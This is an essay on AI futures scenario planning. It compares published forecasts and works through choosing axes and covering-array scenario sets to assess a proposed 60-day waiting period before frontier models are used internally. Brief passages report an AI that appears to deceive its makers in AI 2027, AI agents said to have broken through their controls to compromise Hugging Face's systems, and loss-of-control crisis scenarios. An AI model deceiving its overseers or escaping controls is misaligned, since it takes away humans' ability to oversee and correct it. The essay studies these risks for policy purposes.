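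The AI Futures Project team wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the whole story and wrote it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending. After finishing the first, called "race", they added a more hopeful one, "slowdown", that starts from roughly the same premises. The two split when a small committee decides whether to keep using an AI that seems to be deceiving its makers. The sequel, *AI 2040*, sums up the earlier forecast as either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

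### The case for a single path

Someone writing a scenario period by period has to explain what causes fast progress, whereas a grid can simply put it at one end of an axis. In the late 2025 section of AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain is building the world's largest data centres because training its next model will take 4 × 10²⁷ calculations, 200 times as many as GPT-4. If nobody could supply the chips or the electricity, a careful writer would notice that the story could not continue as written. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that describing the whole picture showed them connections they had missed and changed their minds about what was likely.

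Concrete claims are also easier to check. Kokotajlo correctly predicted sweeping controls on chip exports and $100 million training runs in a rougher scenario he wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. Readers can also identify the many other things he got wrong.

The usual objection to a single storyline is that readers take it for the only possible future. The team encouraged this by calling the story their best guess and predictive accuracy their goal. In November 2025 they had to add a note about the date. When they published, 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median estimates were somewhat later. For example, a forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15% and 2029 10%, and spread the other 55% over later years. The most likely year would then be 2027, but the chance of arrival before 2030 would be only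 45%.

A long story is also less likely than any of its steps. If each of its 20 steps has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about a 12% chance. But added detail tends to make a story more convincing, as Tetlock found with his experts on Canada. Kokotajlo and colleagues did describe their story as one of many possible futures, and planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives.

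The second ending helps less than it might in testing a plan, because both endings follow the same years of rapid progress and neither shows what happens if AI stalls. The story in effect has one axis, the committee's decision, so an official who wants to vary anything else has to write a new story.

### A future that governments choose

The same group published its sequel, *AI 2040*, in July 2026 (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). They call it a recommendation and not a prediction, though they think it plausible enough to aim for. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act together to delay it until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Countries accept "mutually assured compute destruction", a version of nuclear deterrence in which the targets are computers.

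In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind, and very few people make the choice that matters, late in the story. In the sequel, by contrast, governments decide how fast AI improves and how many companies can build it. Readers can therefore compare a future with an agreement and one without, as the climate scenarios of 2026 let them compare stronger and weaker policies.

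In the story, the economy also grows fast despite slower AI development. According to a footnote that one reader quoted under the announcement, the average person's real wealth grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, even with severe limits on AI and robots. That figure is extraordinary and depends on the team's own economic model, but it gives a finance minister a reason not to assume that a treaty means stagnation.

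Like Shell's Sky scenario, this one is better for finding out what success would require than for preparing for failure, so the AI Futures Project published supplements on verification and on covert AI projects. On the day of publication, another reader, Csaba Tóth, said he could not find a possibility in the document in which the US government simply takes over the AI companies, though he thought the political motives for a takeover were strong. Even a very detailed story with many possibilities can miss a move that an outsider notices.

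### One axis for capability

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, varied how fast AI improves. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describe four rates of progress. For each they estimate the longest tasks that AI could finish more than half the time in mid-2030, measured by how long a human expert would take. They also score nine abilities, from language to robotics, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level:

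| Scenario | Growth in task length | Software | Using websites | Simulated robot arm | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Stops at double the 2025 level | 4 hours | 4 minutes | 3 minutes | 2 to 3 |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | 1 hour | 1 hour | 2 to 4 |
| Progress Continues | Doubles at the 2025 pace | 24 days | 14 days | 2 days | 3 to 4 |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster | Over a month | Over a month | Over a month | 4 to 5 |

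Hobbs and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. The experts they consulted mostly expected something like Progress Slows or Progress Continues, but all of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible.

The four scenarios assume that different abilities keep improving at their present relative rates, which merges nine uncertainties into one. Eight shorter variants partly separate them. In "Forgetful AI", for example, systems reason and create well but can't learn on the job, and in "Digital-Only AI" they remain poor at physical work. These variants handle uneven progress better than the single capability score in the British set does. But each is paired with only one rate of progress, so none combines forgetful AI with otherwise dramatic acceleration.

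The lowest OECD scenario, Progress Stalls, was out of date before it was published. It allows for AI completing four-hour software tasks in 2030, but METR estimated in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 could already complete tasks of nearly five hours. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite this estimate in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field for RAND. The OECD team stopped gathering evidence in October 2025 and published in February 2026, so the gap is due more to the speed of the field than to carelessness. The team also mentions that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau, but did not write a scenario for this, although it would now be much more useful than the stall they chose.

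Regulation, investment and public opinion appear only as possible causes of each rate of progress. Progress might stall because the technology reaches a limit, investors withdraw, the public becomes wary or governments intervene, and all four lead to the same scenario. The cause may not matter to an education ministry that wants to know what AI will be able to do, but it would matter to a finance ministry, because a collapse in investment could also bring down banks.

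*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) derives even more of each scenario from AI capability. It uses a model in which displaced workers look for jobs in other occupations to calculate growth, wages and unemployment under different paths of AI progress. Its three scenarios range from modest to extreme change. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030 and raises unemployment by a tenth of a point.

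### Two axes and 362 answers

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, chose two axes and asked experts where the world would be on them in 2035. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power by 2035*, report 362 responses, collected between April and June 2026. One axis runs from two or three actors able to build the most advanced AI to dozens. The other runs from common rules with enforcement to a separate, competing framework in each major country. The questionnaire, the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI and the Next Global Order*, names the four quadrants:

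| | Two or three developers | Dozens of developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Common, enforced rules** | Regulated Bipolarity | Inclusive Governance |
| **Competing national rules** | Contested Hegemony | Fragmented Multipolarity |

More than 80% of respondents expected governance to be closer to fragmented than to coherent. They split on the number of developers, with 46% expecting concentration and 54% expecting AI to spread. Only 10% chose a point near the middle, so an average would have described a world that few of them expected.

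The majority also depended on who answered. Only 32% of respondents aged 65 or over expected concentration, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49. Without the oldest group, about 57% would have expected concentration, reversing the majority. The respondents were mostly North American and knew more about international relations than about AI, so the survey reflects opinion in foreign policy circles.

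UNDP's test treats disagreement as a sign of uncertainty, which makes the number of developers a good axis and governance a poor one. A workshop that dropped factors on which most people agreed would have dropped governance, and with it both scenarios with common rules. Brandt and Segal were right to keep those scenarios, because governments can still act to bring about common rules.

The disagreement about developers may really be about technology. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal suggest that one camp expects progress to require ever more data and computing power, which few can afford, while the other expects breakthroughs that make advanced models small and cheap. If so, the axis combines the cost of building AI with the number of developers, although one can change without the other. For instance,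 models could become cheap while governments license only three companies.

The governance axis fails the test that Roth and colleagues' work suggests, because both of its poles could be false at once. The major countries might have no AI rules, or common rules that nobody enforces.

Neither axis measures how capable AI will be. The questionnaire defines the frontier as whatever is most advanced at the time, so someone who expects superintelligence and someone who expects a plateau can choose the same point, even though two companies with superintelligence would be a very different problem from two companies with slightly better chatbots.

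### Four scenarios for business

The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs by 2030* (2026) uses two axes, the advance of AI and the readiness of the workforce. In the scenario "Supercharged Progress", both are high, and many jobs disappear while new occupations grow quickly. These axes suit an employer deciding how much to spend on training. They also make a bad outcome look like the result of a skills shortage, when it might come from a trade war or a new law, which the axes leave out.

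*Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (Snyder, 2026), which Wharton published on 24 November, is also for business leaders. It begins with conflicting signals from the previous six months. One was that AI agents broke through their controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Starting from recent events avoids the outdated evidence that weakened the OECD's low scenario, but it can make whatever has been in the news look more uncertain and more important than slower changes.

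### Gaps that reviewers found

Sarma and colleagues think the methods for forecasting advanced AI are immature. Few of the predicted dates have arrived, so there is no good record of which forecasters to trust, and the tests used to measure progress often become too easy within two years. They want outsiders to challenge the assumptions of influential models, and they want forecasters to be independent of the organisations they make predictions about. By that standard, the economic scenarios from Korinek and colleagues need an outside check, because Anthropic's institute published them.

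Definitions cause some of the confusion. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation requires companies to deploy the machines as well as build them. The 69-year gap is a strong reason to give capability and adoption separate axes.

The reviewers also recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate how a date would change if a government acted differently. For example, *AI 2040* puts superintelligence in 2030 or 2040, depending on whether an agreement is reached. A minister who is given only a 20% chance of some event can't tell whether a policy would change it.

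The review itself mostly assumes that investment and progress will continue, though perhaps at varying rates. Sarma and colleagues list possible causes of a long stagnation, including tighter credit, a public backlash and regulation, but do not develop that scenario. They also disclose that language models from three companies drafted most of the text, and say they watched for blind spots the models might share.

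### Society's reaction as a cause

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to scenarios in which technology advances and society merely adjusts. He mainly criticises two accounts from 2025 in which people gradually lose influence to AI. In both, he argues, every feedback loop makes matters worse and hardly anyone organises to stop it.

Jedlička argues that because people act on what they believe, the expectation of superhuman AI could cause an upheaval before anyone has built it, just as a sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. He calls this a "social singularity". If he is right, the public's reaction can't be calculated from the level of AI capability, and scenarios should branch on that reaction. In one branch, workers and companies that depend on the AI industry might defend it successfully. In another, displaced workers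 might force a government to restrict it. Different regions could take different branches, and Jedlička thinks the European Union may be better placed than others to absorb job losses.

His historical evidence is mixed. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, but as he concedes, the direct effect was often short-lived. He argues more convincingly that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals who may find it easier to organise. The Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 won limits on the use of AI.

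Brandt and Segal asked respondents what effect large protests against AI would have. About 54% thought protests would have minimal effect on how many actors could build advanced AI. On governance, 44% expected protests to make it more coherent and 35% expected little effect. By comparison, over 70% expected a serious accident to bring more coherent rules. These answers support a branch for public reaction more strongly in governance than in technology, though the respondents study governments more than protest movements.

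### Which uncertainties hardly anyone varies

A public backlash appears in several of these exercises, but only as a cause or a sudden event. Nobody has made it an axis, so planners can't compare a hostile public with a friendly one at the same level of AI capability. An economic crisis gets similar treatment. Hobbs and colleagues link a sharp fall in investment to slower progress or none, which leaves out a crash during which AI keeps improving. Such a crash is plausible, since the internet kept spreading after the dot-com crash of 2000.

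*AI 2040* is built around negotiated slowing, which had been missing. None of these sets has an axis for the moral status of AI systems, meaning whether people can wrong them, and the Council on Foreign Relations did not ask about it. Jedlička comes closest, noting that people already attribute sentience to AI and may form close bonds with it. If a large country gave AI systems legal protection, companies might lose the freedom to copy, retrain or delete them. That could happen at quite different levels of capability, whether or not the systems could suffer.

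| Uncertainty | Who varies it | How it appears elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, or how fast it grows | Hobbs and colleagues, Korinek and colleagues, World Economic Forum, Government Office for Science, Centre for Future Generations | Grows fast in both endings of *AI 2027* |
| Who can build or obtain advanced AI | Brandt and Segal, Government Office for Science, Centre for Future Generations | Part of the plan in *AI 2040* |
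| International rules or cooperation | Brandt and Segal, Government Office for Science, Centre for Future Generations | Part of the plan in *AI 2040* |
| Whether AI stays under control | Kokotajlo and colleagues, through two endings; Government Office for Science; Centre for Future Generations | Not an axis for the OECD |
| Adoption, jobs or workers' readiness | World Economic Forum, Government Office for Science | A result of capability for Korinek and colleagues |
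| Negotiated limits or slowing | Centre for Future Generations, as a safety agreement | The recommended future in *AI 2040*; an event for Brandt and Segal |
| Public backlash | Nobody | A cause for Hobbs and colleagues; an event for Brandt and Segal; partly covered by the British adoption axis |
| Economic crisis | Nobody | A fall in investment is a cause for Hobbs and colleagues |
| Moral status of AI systems | Nobody | Jedlička discusses the public's belief in AI sentience |

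## How to choose axes for scenarios of the AI transition

The omissions in past exercises follow patterns, so a team can check for most of them before it writes any stories. The steps below apply those checks to one decision: whether the US government should adopt a law that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in November 2026. The law would make developers wait before using a much stronger AI model to help build the next one.

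### State the decision and its alternatives

AI models already help engineers build better models, which then help build the next ones. Amodei thinks this loop could soon run without people understanding it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes his proposal for a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. Anthropic has begun a 14-day version as an experiment. Its staff may still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*.

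The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) treats the shorter wait as a sign of commercial pressure on AI companies. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waited 90 days alone could fall behind, which is an argument for a law requiring all of them to wait.

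Axes will be vague if the decision they are meant to inform is vague. A post by annawang (2026), *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, breaks the design of such a delay into three choices: how long the wait lasts, what it blocks and when it starts. In annawang's preferred version, the wait starts when the developer files a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor. The rule covers any model substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so a developer cannot escape it by making many small improvements.

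The decision for this example is whether federal law should bar developers from using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones until 60 days after they file its fingerprint. The team should also list the alternatives, including no rule, a nine-month wait and a complete pause, or the brief will exclude them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years. An official who starts from either view rules out one of the options.

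### Choose uncertainties that would change the answer

The team can test each uncertainty by imagining that they learn the outcome tomorrow. If the rule would look equally good either way, the uncertainty is not a useful axis for this decision. The moral status of AI systems probably fails this test. A public backlash matters mostly because it would affect how strictly later governments enforce the rule. Both might be essential axes for a different decision, such as whether companies may delete old models.

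The pace of progress is clearly a suitable axis, because policy choices depend on it. For example, if AI hardly speeds up AI research, pausing AI development would prevent little harm. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that much of the remaining disagreement about AI policy comes from differing expectations about how quickly advanced AI will transform the world.

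Another obvious candidate is "rivalry with China", which runs from a China that is far behind and cooperative to one that is close behind and hostile. This axis bundles two variables that can change independently. Chinese developers could be close behind while Beijing makes them wait too, or far behind while Beijing refuses to make them wait. The team should therefore use two axes, one for the gap between the countries' developers and one for China's own rules.

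The sponsor's conduct also needs an axis, because the officials who write the law cannot control how a later president enforces it. Global Trends, written by intelligence analysts, went wrong by treating American policy as fixed. The last axis is whether 60 days of testing find the faults that matter, since the wait does little for safety if testers learn nothing.

The team then writes each pole as an event that an outsider could observe by the end of 2029:

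| Axis | Low pole | High pole | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress | Evaluators find the leading developer back at its 2024–25 pace | They find ten times that pace | About twice that pace |
| Chinese developers | Their best model is over 18 months behind the best American one | It is under 3 months behind | Up to 6 to 12 months behind |
| Chinese rule | Beijing says it will impose no wait | Chinese law requires a wait of at least 60 days | A hotline with Washington for AI incidents |
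| American enforcement | The agency exempts every company that asks | It stops a company from using a model early | No federal wait; Anthropic waits 14 days by choice |
| Testing | 60-day tests had found under a tenth of the serious faults known a year later | They had found over nine tenths | Nobody publishes the figure |

The last column shows whether today lies well inside each range. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, which estimated the twofold pace, would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. A low pole of 1.5 or a high pole of 3 might therefore already be true, while poles of 1 and 10 leave more room. That room matters because AI passed part of the low pole in the British government's 2026 scenarios within three months.

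The estimate of China's position is Amodei's, as Parekh reports it, and American policy could change that position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. A team that wanted to test tighter chip export controls would treat them as an option for the government rather than build them into the axis.

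The testing axis is the weakest of the five. annawang warns that more capable models have problems that are hard to find in a short period, such as those that appear when many copies work together. Without a published figure, nobody can be sure that the present situation falls within the axis's range. Amodei also wants companies to disclose serious incidents, which would help to supply that figure.

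### List every combination and log the exclusions

The grid below shows all 32 combinations. A number marks a combination the team chose as a scenario, and a dash marks one that remained possible but that the team did not write up.

| Pace, Chinese developers, Chinese rule | Waived, tests miss most | Waived, tests find most | Enforced, tests miss most | Enforced, tests find most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
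| Old pace, far behind, no wait | 1 | – | – | – |
| Old pace, far behind, wait | – | – | – | 6 |
| Old pace, close, no wait | – | 5 | – | – |
| Old pace, close, wait | Excluded | Excluded | – | – |
| Tenfold, far behind, no wait | – | – | – | – |
| Tenfold, far behind, wait | 3 | – | – | – |
| Tenfold, close, no wait | – | – | 2 | – |
| Tenfold, close, wait | Excluded | Excluded | – | 4 |

The four exclusions all rest on a forecast that the Chinese government would be unlikely to keep holding its companies back if Chinese developers were within three months of the lead and American companies had stopped waiting. Because this is a forecast, the team should record in the log who made it and what would overturn it. For example, the team would reverse all four exclusions if the Chinese government ordered a leading Chinese developer to slow down because officials feared losing control of its models.

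The log should also record exclusions that the team considered and rejected. For example, someone will probably argue that an enforced wait and tenfold progress cannot occur together, because the wait is meant to prevent such speed. Excluding that pair would remove eight combinations, including those that test the rule hardest.

Modelling gives good reason to keep scenarios in which progress becomes very fast despite an enforced wait. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate a delay of about four months for superintelligence. The delays are short because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only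 slightly weaker than the new one. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't independently confirm each other. But if they are even roughly right, progress could still become very fast under an enforced wait, though it would happen later.

### Cover every pair with six scenarios

The team now has 28 combinations and needs a set small enough to use. These six scenarios include every pair of poles from different axes:

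| Scenario | Pace | Chinese developers | Chinese rule | American enforcement | 60-day tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Quiet Years | Old pace | Far behind | No wait | Waived | Miss most |
| 2. Waiting Alone | Tenfold | Close | No wait | Enforced | Miss most |
| 3. Paper Rule | Tenfold | Far behind | Wait | Waived | Miss most |
| 4. Shared Brake | Tenfold | Close | Wait | Enforced | Find most |
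| 5. Level Race | Old pace | Close | No wait | Waived | Find most |
| 6. Double Caution | Old pace | Far behind | Wait | Enforced | Find most |

This is the six-scenario pattern from the first section. For example, pace is high in scenarios 2, 3 and 4, and Chinese developers are close in 2, 4 and 5.

The six scenarios include all four combinations of high and low for any two axes. Both axes are low in Quiet Years. Each axis is high in three of the other five scenarios, and no two axes are high in the same three. Any two groups of three drawn from five scenarios must overlap, so both axes are high in at least one scenario. Because the groups are the same size but not identical, each also includes a scenario that the other lacks, which gives the two mixed combinations.

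There are ten ways to choose three scenarios from five, so the same method works for up to ten axes. Ten axes have 180 pairs of poles, and six scenarios can show every pair. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) gives the general rule: n scenarios can cover at most as many two-way axes as there are ways to choose n/2 items, rounded up, from n − 1. Five scenarios can cover up to four axes, six up to ten and seven up to fifteen.

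*Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays* (2011) credits the solution for even numbers of scenarios to Rényi, and the solution for all numbers to Katona and, independently, to Kleitman and Spencer. A planner can build the table without repeating the proof by using the free software described in SageMath's *Covering arrays* (2022).

The five scenarios in the British government's first AI set used five axes but included only 24 of the 40 possible pairs of poles, which shows how much the choice of combinations matters. A team using the method can swap the poles of any axis throughout the table and still cover every pair, so it can make the combination it fears most the first scenario. It must then check the new table for combinations it had excluded.

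### Test the wait in two futures

The team can now turn rows of the table into stories. In Waiting Alone, the leading American developers of 2029 make progress ten times as fast as they once did. The agency enforces the 60-day wait and has stopped one company from using a new model early. China imposes no wait, and its best model is ten weeks behind the best American one. Testers work hard during the 60 days, but the worst faults appear only after thousands of copies of a model have worked together for months.

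If Gould and Bostock's estimate holds in this future, the rule delays American companies by about four months, which is longer than their lead. A Chinese developer could well overtake them, and the testers have found few of the faults that matter. A longer wait might reveal more faults but would also delay the Americans further. The rule would work much better if Washington had persuaded Beijing to adopt it, so officials should start those talks before they need Beijing's answer.

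In Paper Rule, progress is just as fast, but the best Chinese model is 20 months behind. Beijing makes its developers wait because it fears models it cannot control. A new American president considers the rule a burden, and the agency exempts every company that asks. Few people in a Washington workshop would propose a future in which Beijing is the more cautious government, but full pair coverage requires at least one such scenario.

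The rule has no effect in this future because the power to grant exemptions means nobody in America waits. A four-month delay would still leave the Americans more than a year ahead, so they could wait much longer than 60 days, and the poor results from short tests would justify doing so. annawang suggests a narrower power, under which an auditor could release one named model early to deal with a specific emergency, and another body would have to confirm or revoke the decision.

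The 60-day rule helps most in Shared Brake, where both countries wait and the tests find nearly all the faults. In the three scenarios at the old pace, it has much less to prevent. A government that used these scenarios might still pass the law, but it would limit exemptions, let the agency lengthen the wait and pursue a matching Chinese rule. It would also know that 60 days is far shorter than the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped for in an earlier essay, quoted by Gould and Bostock.

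### Decide in advance when to replace the axes

Even good axes go out of date. The team should name the events that would end their usefulness while nobody has a stake in defending them:

| Event | Why the axes would need changing |
|---|---|
| Evaluators find progress at more than ten times the old pace | The real outcome lies beyond the high pole |
| Washington and Beijing sign a treaty on waiting periods | The two countries' rules no longer vary separately |
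| The US government takes over the leading AI companies | The enforcer and the developer are the same |
| A developer outside both countries takes the lead | The gap with China no longer measures the main competition |

Sarma and colleagues suggest other triggers. They think planners should revise the assumptions behind their slower scenarios if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. They also think annual reviews would be too slow if such changes come in the late 2020s.

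Forecasts moved quickly in the autumn of 2026. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. After METR published its estimate in November, he and his colleagues all expected it to arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed progress. They may be wrong, but a government that reviews its scenarios every four years would miss changes like this. Reviewing them every three months seems more sensible.

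### Or use three axes and fill every corner

Mengesha and colleagues apply their rule of setting axes in advance and filling every corner to four classes of AI crisis, with three two-way axes for each:

| Class of crisis | Axes |
|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | Whether few or many hold the capability; whether the harm is tangible; whether AI has improved itself |
| Concentration of power | Whether someone intends the outcome; whether the actor has authority; whether AI acts without human approval |
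| AI and biology | Whether someone intends the outcome; whether the actor has authority; whether few or many hold the capability |
| AI and cyberattacks | Whether someone intends the outcome; whether few or many hold the capability; whether AI acts without human approval |

Choosing the axes first makes it harder for researchers to pick axes that suit the stories they already like. Writing a scenario for every corner also covers all the three-way combinations, which six scenarios on five axes cannot do. Four classes with eight corners each would make 32 scenarios, but the full set has 28, so a few corners apparently have no scenario.

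Each class omits factors beyond its three axes. For example, the cyberattack scenarios don't systematically vary whether AI has begun to improve itself. When several scenarios fitted the same corner, Mengesha and colleagues chose the more severe, which suits crisis planning but leaves out milder and perhaps more common versions. They also assume a generally competent government when they judge whether officials could respond in time. This holds the sponsor's conduct fixed, although weak enforcement could turn a manageable incident into a crisis.

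Their pilot offers some evidence that the axes matter. The number of indispensable government capabilities varied about as much within a class of scenarios as between classes. If that holds, a ministry that plans for "a cyberattack" without asking who intended it, or whether an AI acted alone, will miss important differences. The evidence is thin, because the researchers had assessed only 13 of 65 capabilities, each with at most two raters.

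For the waiting period, a team using only three axes would have to drop either American enforcement or another uncertainty that could reverse the answer, so five axes and six scenarios seem better. An emergency service deciding what equipment to buy may do better with three axes and a scenario for each of the eight combinations, even though it would consider fewer uncertainties.

### Objections to choosing scenarios for coverage

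Officials can absorb only a few scenarios. Shell eventually settled on two, and six worlds that each vary in five ways are a lot for a busy minister to take in. But analysts could still test the rule in all six and brief the minister only on Waiting Alone and Paper Rule, where it fails for opposite reasons. They should explain why they chose those two, or the minister may think the rule always fails. A team with more time could write one of the six as a detailed story, since working through events in order exposes gaps that are easy to miss in a short description.

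Some pairs may be impossible. Suppose the team decides that Beijing would never require a wait while Washington waived its own, however far behind the Chinese developers were. The team would then have to drop Paper Rule. The remaining 39 pairs would still fit into six scenarios, although the team would need to rearrange the table. A team risks calling a pair impossible when it is only awkward.

The six scenarios here have a more serious weakness, which they share with the water company's first set. That set covered every pair of outcomes but missed a dangerous combination of three. The scenarios here include 56 of the 80 possible three-way combinations, but none combines tenfold progress, a close Chinese rival and an American government that waives the wait. Yet a president would surely be most tempted to waive it under the first two conditions. The team should add this combination as a seventh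 scenario.

Covering every three-way combination of five axes takes at least ten scenarios, according to Lawrence and colleagues' figures. That may be reasonable for analysts but is probably too many for a workshop. It takes less work to ask which three outcomes would together make the plan fail and check that one of the scenarios includes all three. Where a good computer model exists, scenario discovery can do part of the search for such combinations.

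Including a scenario in the set doesn't show how likely it is. The 60-day rule does the most good in one of the six scenarios, but that doesn't mean it has a one-in-six chance of working. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that leaving scenarios unweighted is not neutral, because the mix of scenarios then acts as the weighting. Three of the six here have slow progress because of how the table is built, while many AI researchers would put the probability of slow progress well below half. If an official must compare the rule's overall costs and benefits, someone has to estimate each scenario's probability after choosing the set.

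Some comparisons depend less on those estimates. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on stronger models. Moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in the baseline, and from 25% to 14% in a lower-risk case. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also takes computing power from research on stronger models. These model results are not forecasts, but they suggest that officials should compare the wait with a minimum share of computing power for safety, even if they disagree about the size of the danger.

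Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, published on the OECD's AI website as their own views. They describe a guide that advises governments to reduce society's vulnerabilities, stop harm from spreading and keep the ability to adapt, instead of relying only on predictions. They also warn that conclusive evidence may arrive too late to prevent harm. This favours a law that lets an agency change the length of the waiting period as evidence arrives, along with stronger defences for hospitals, banks and power grids. Those defences would still be useful in Waiting Alone and Paper Rule, where the wait does little.
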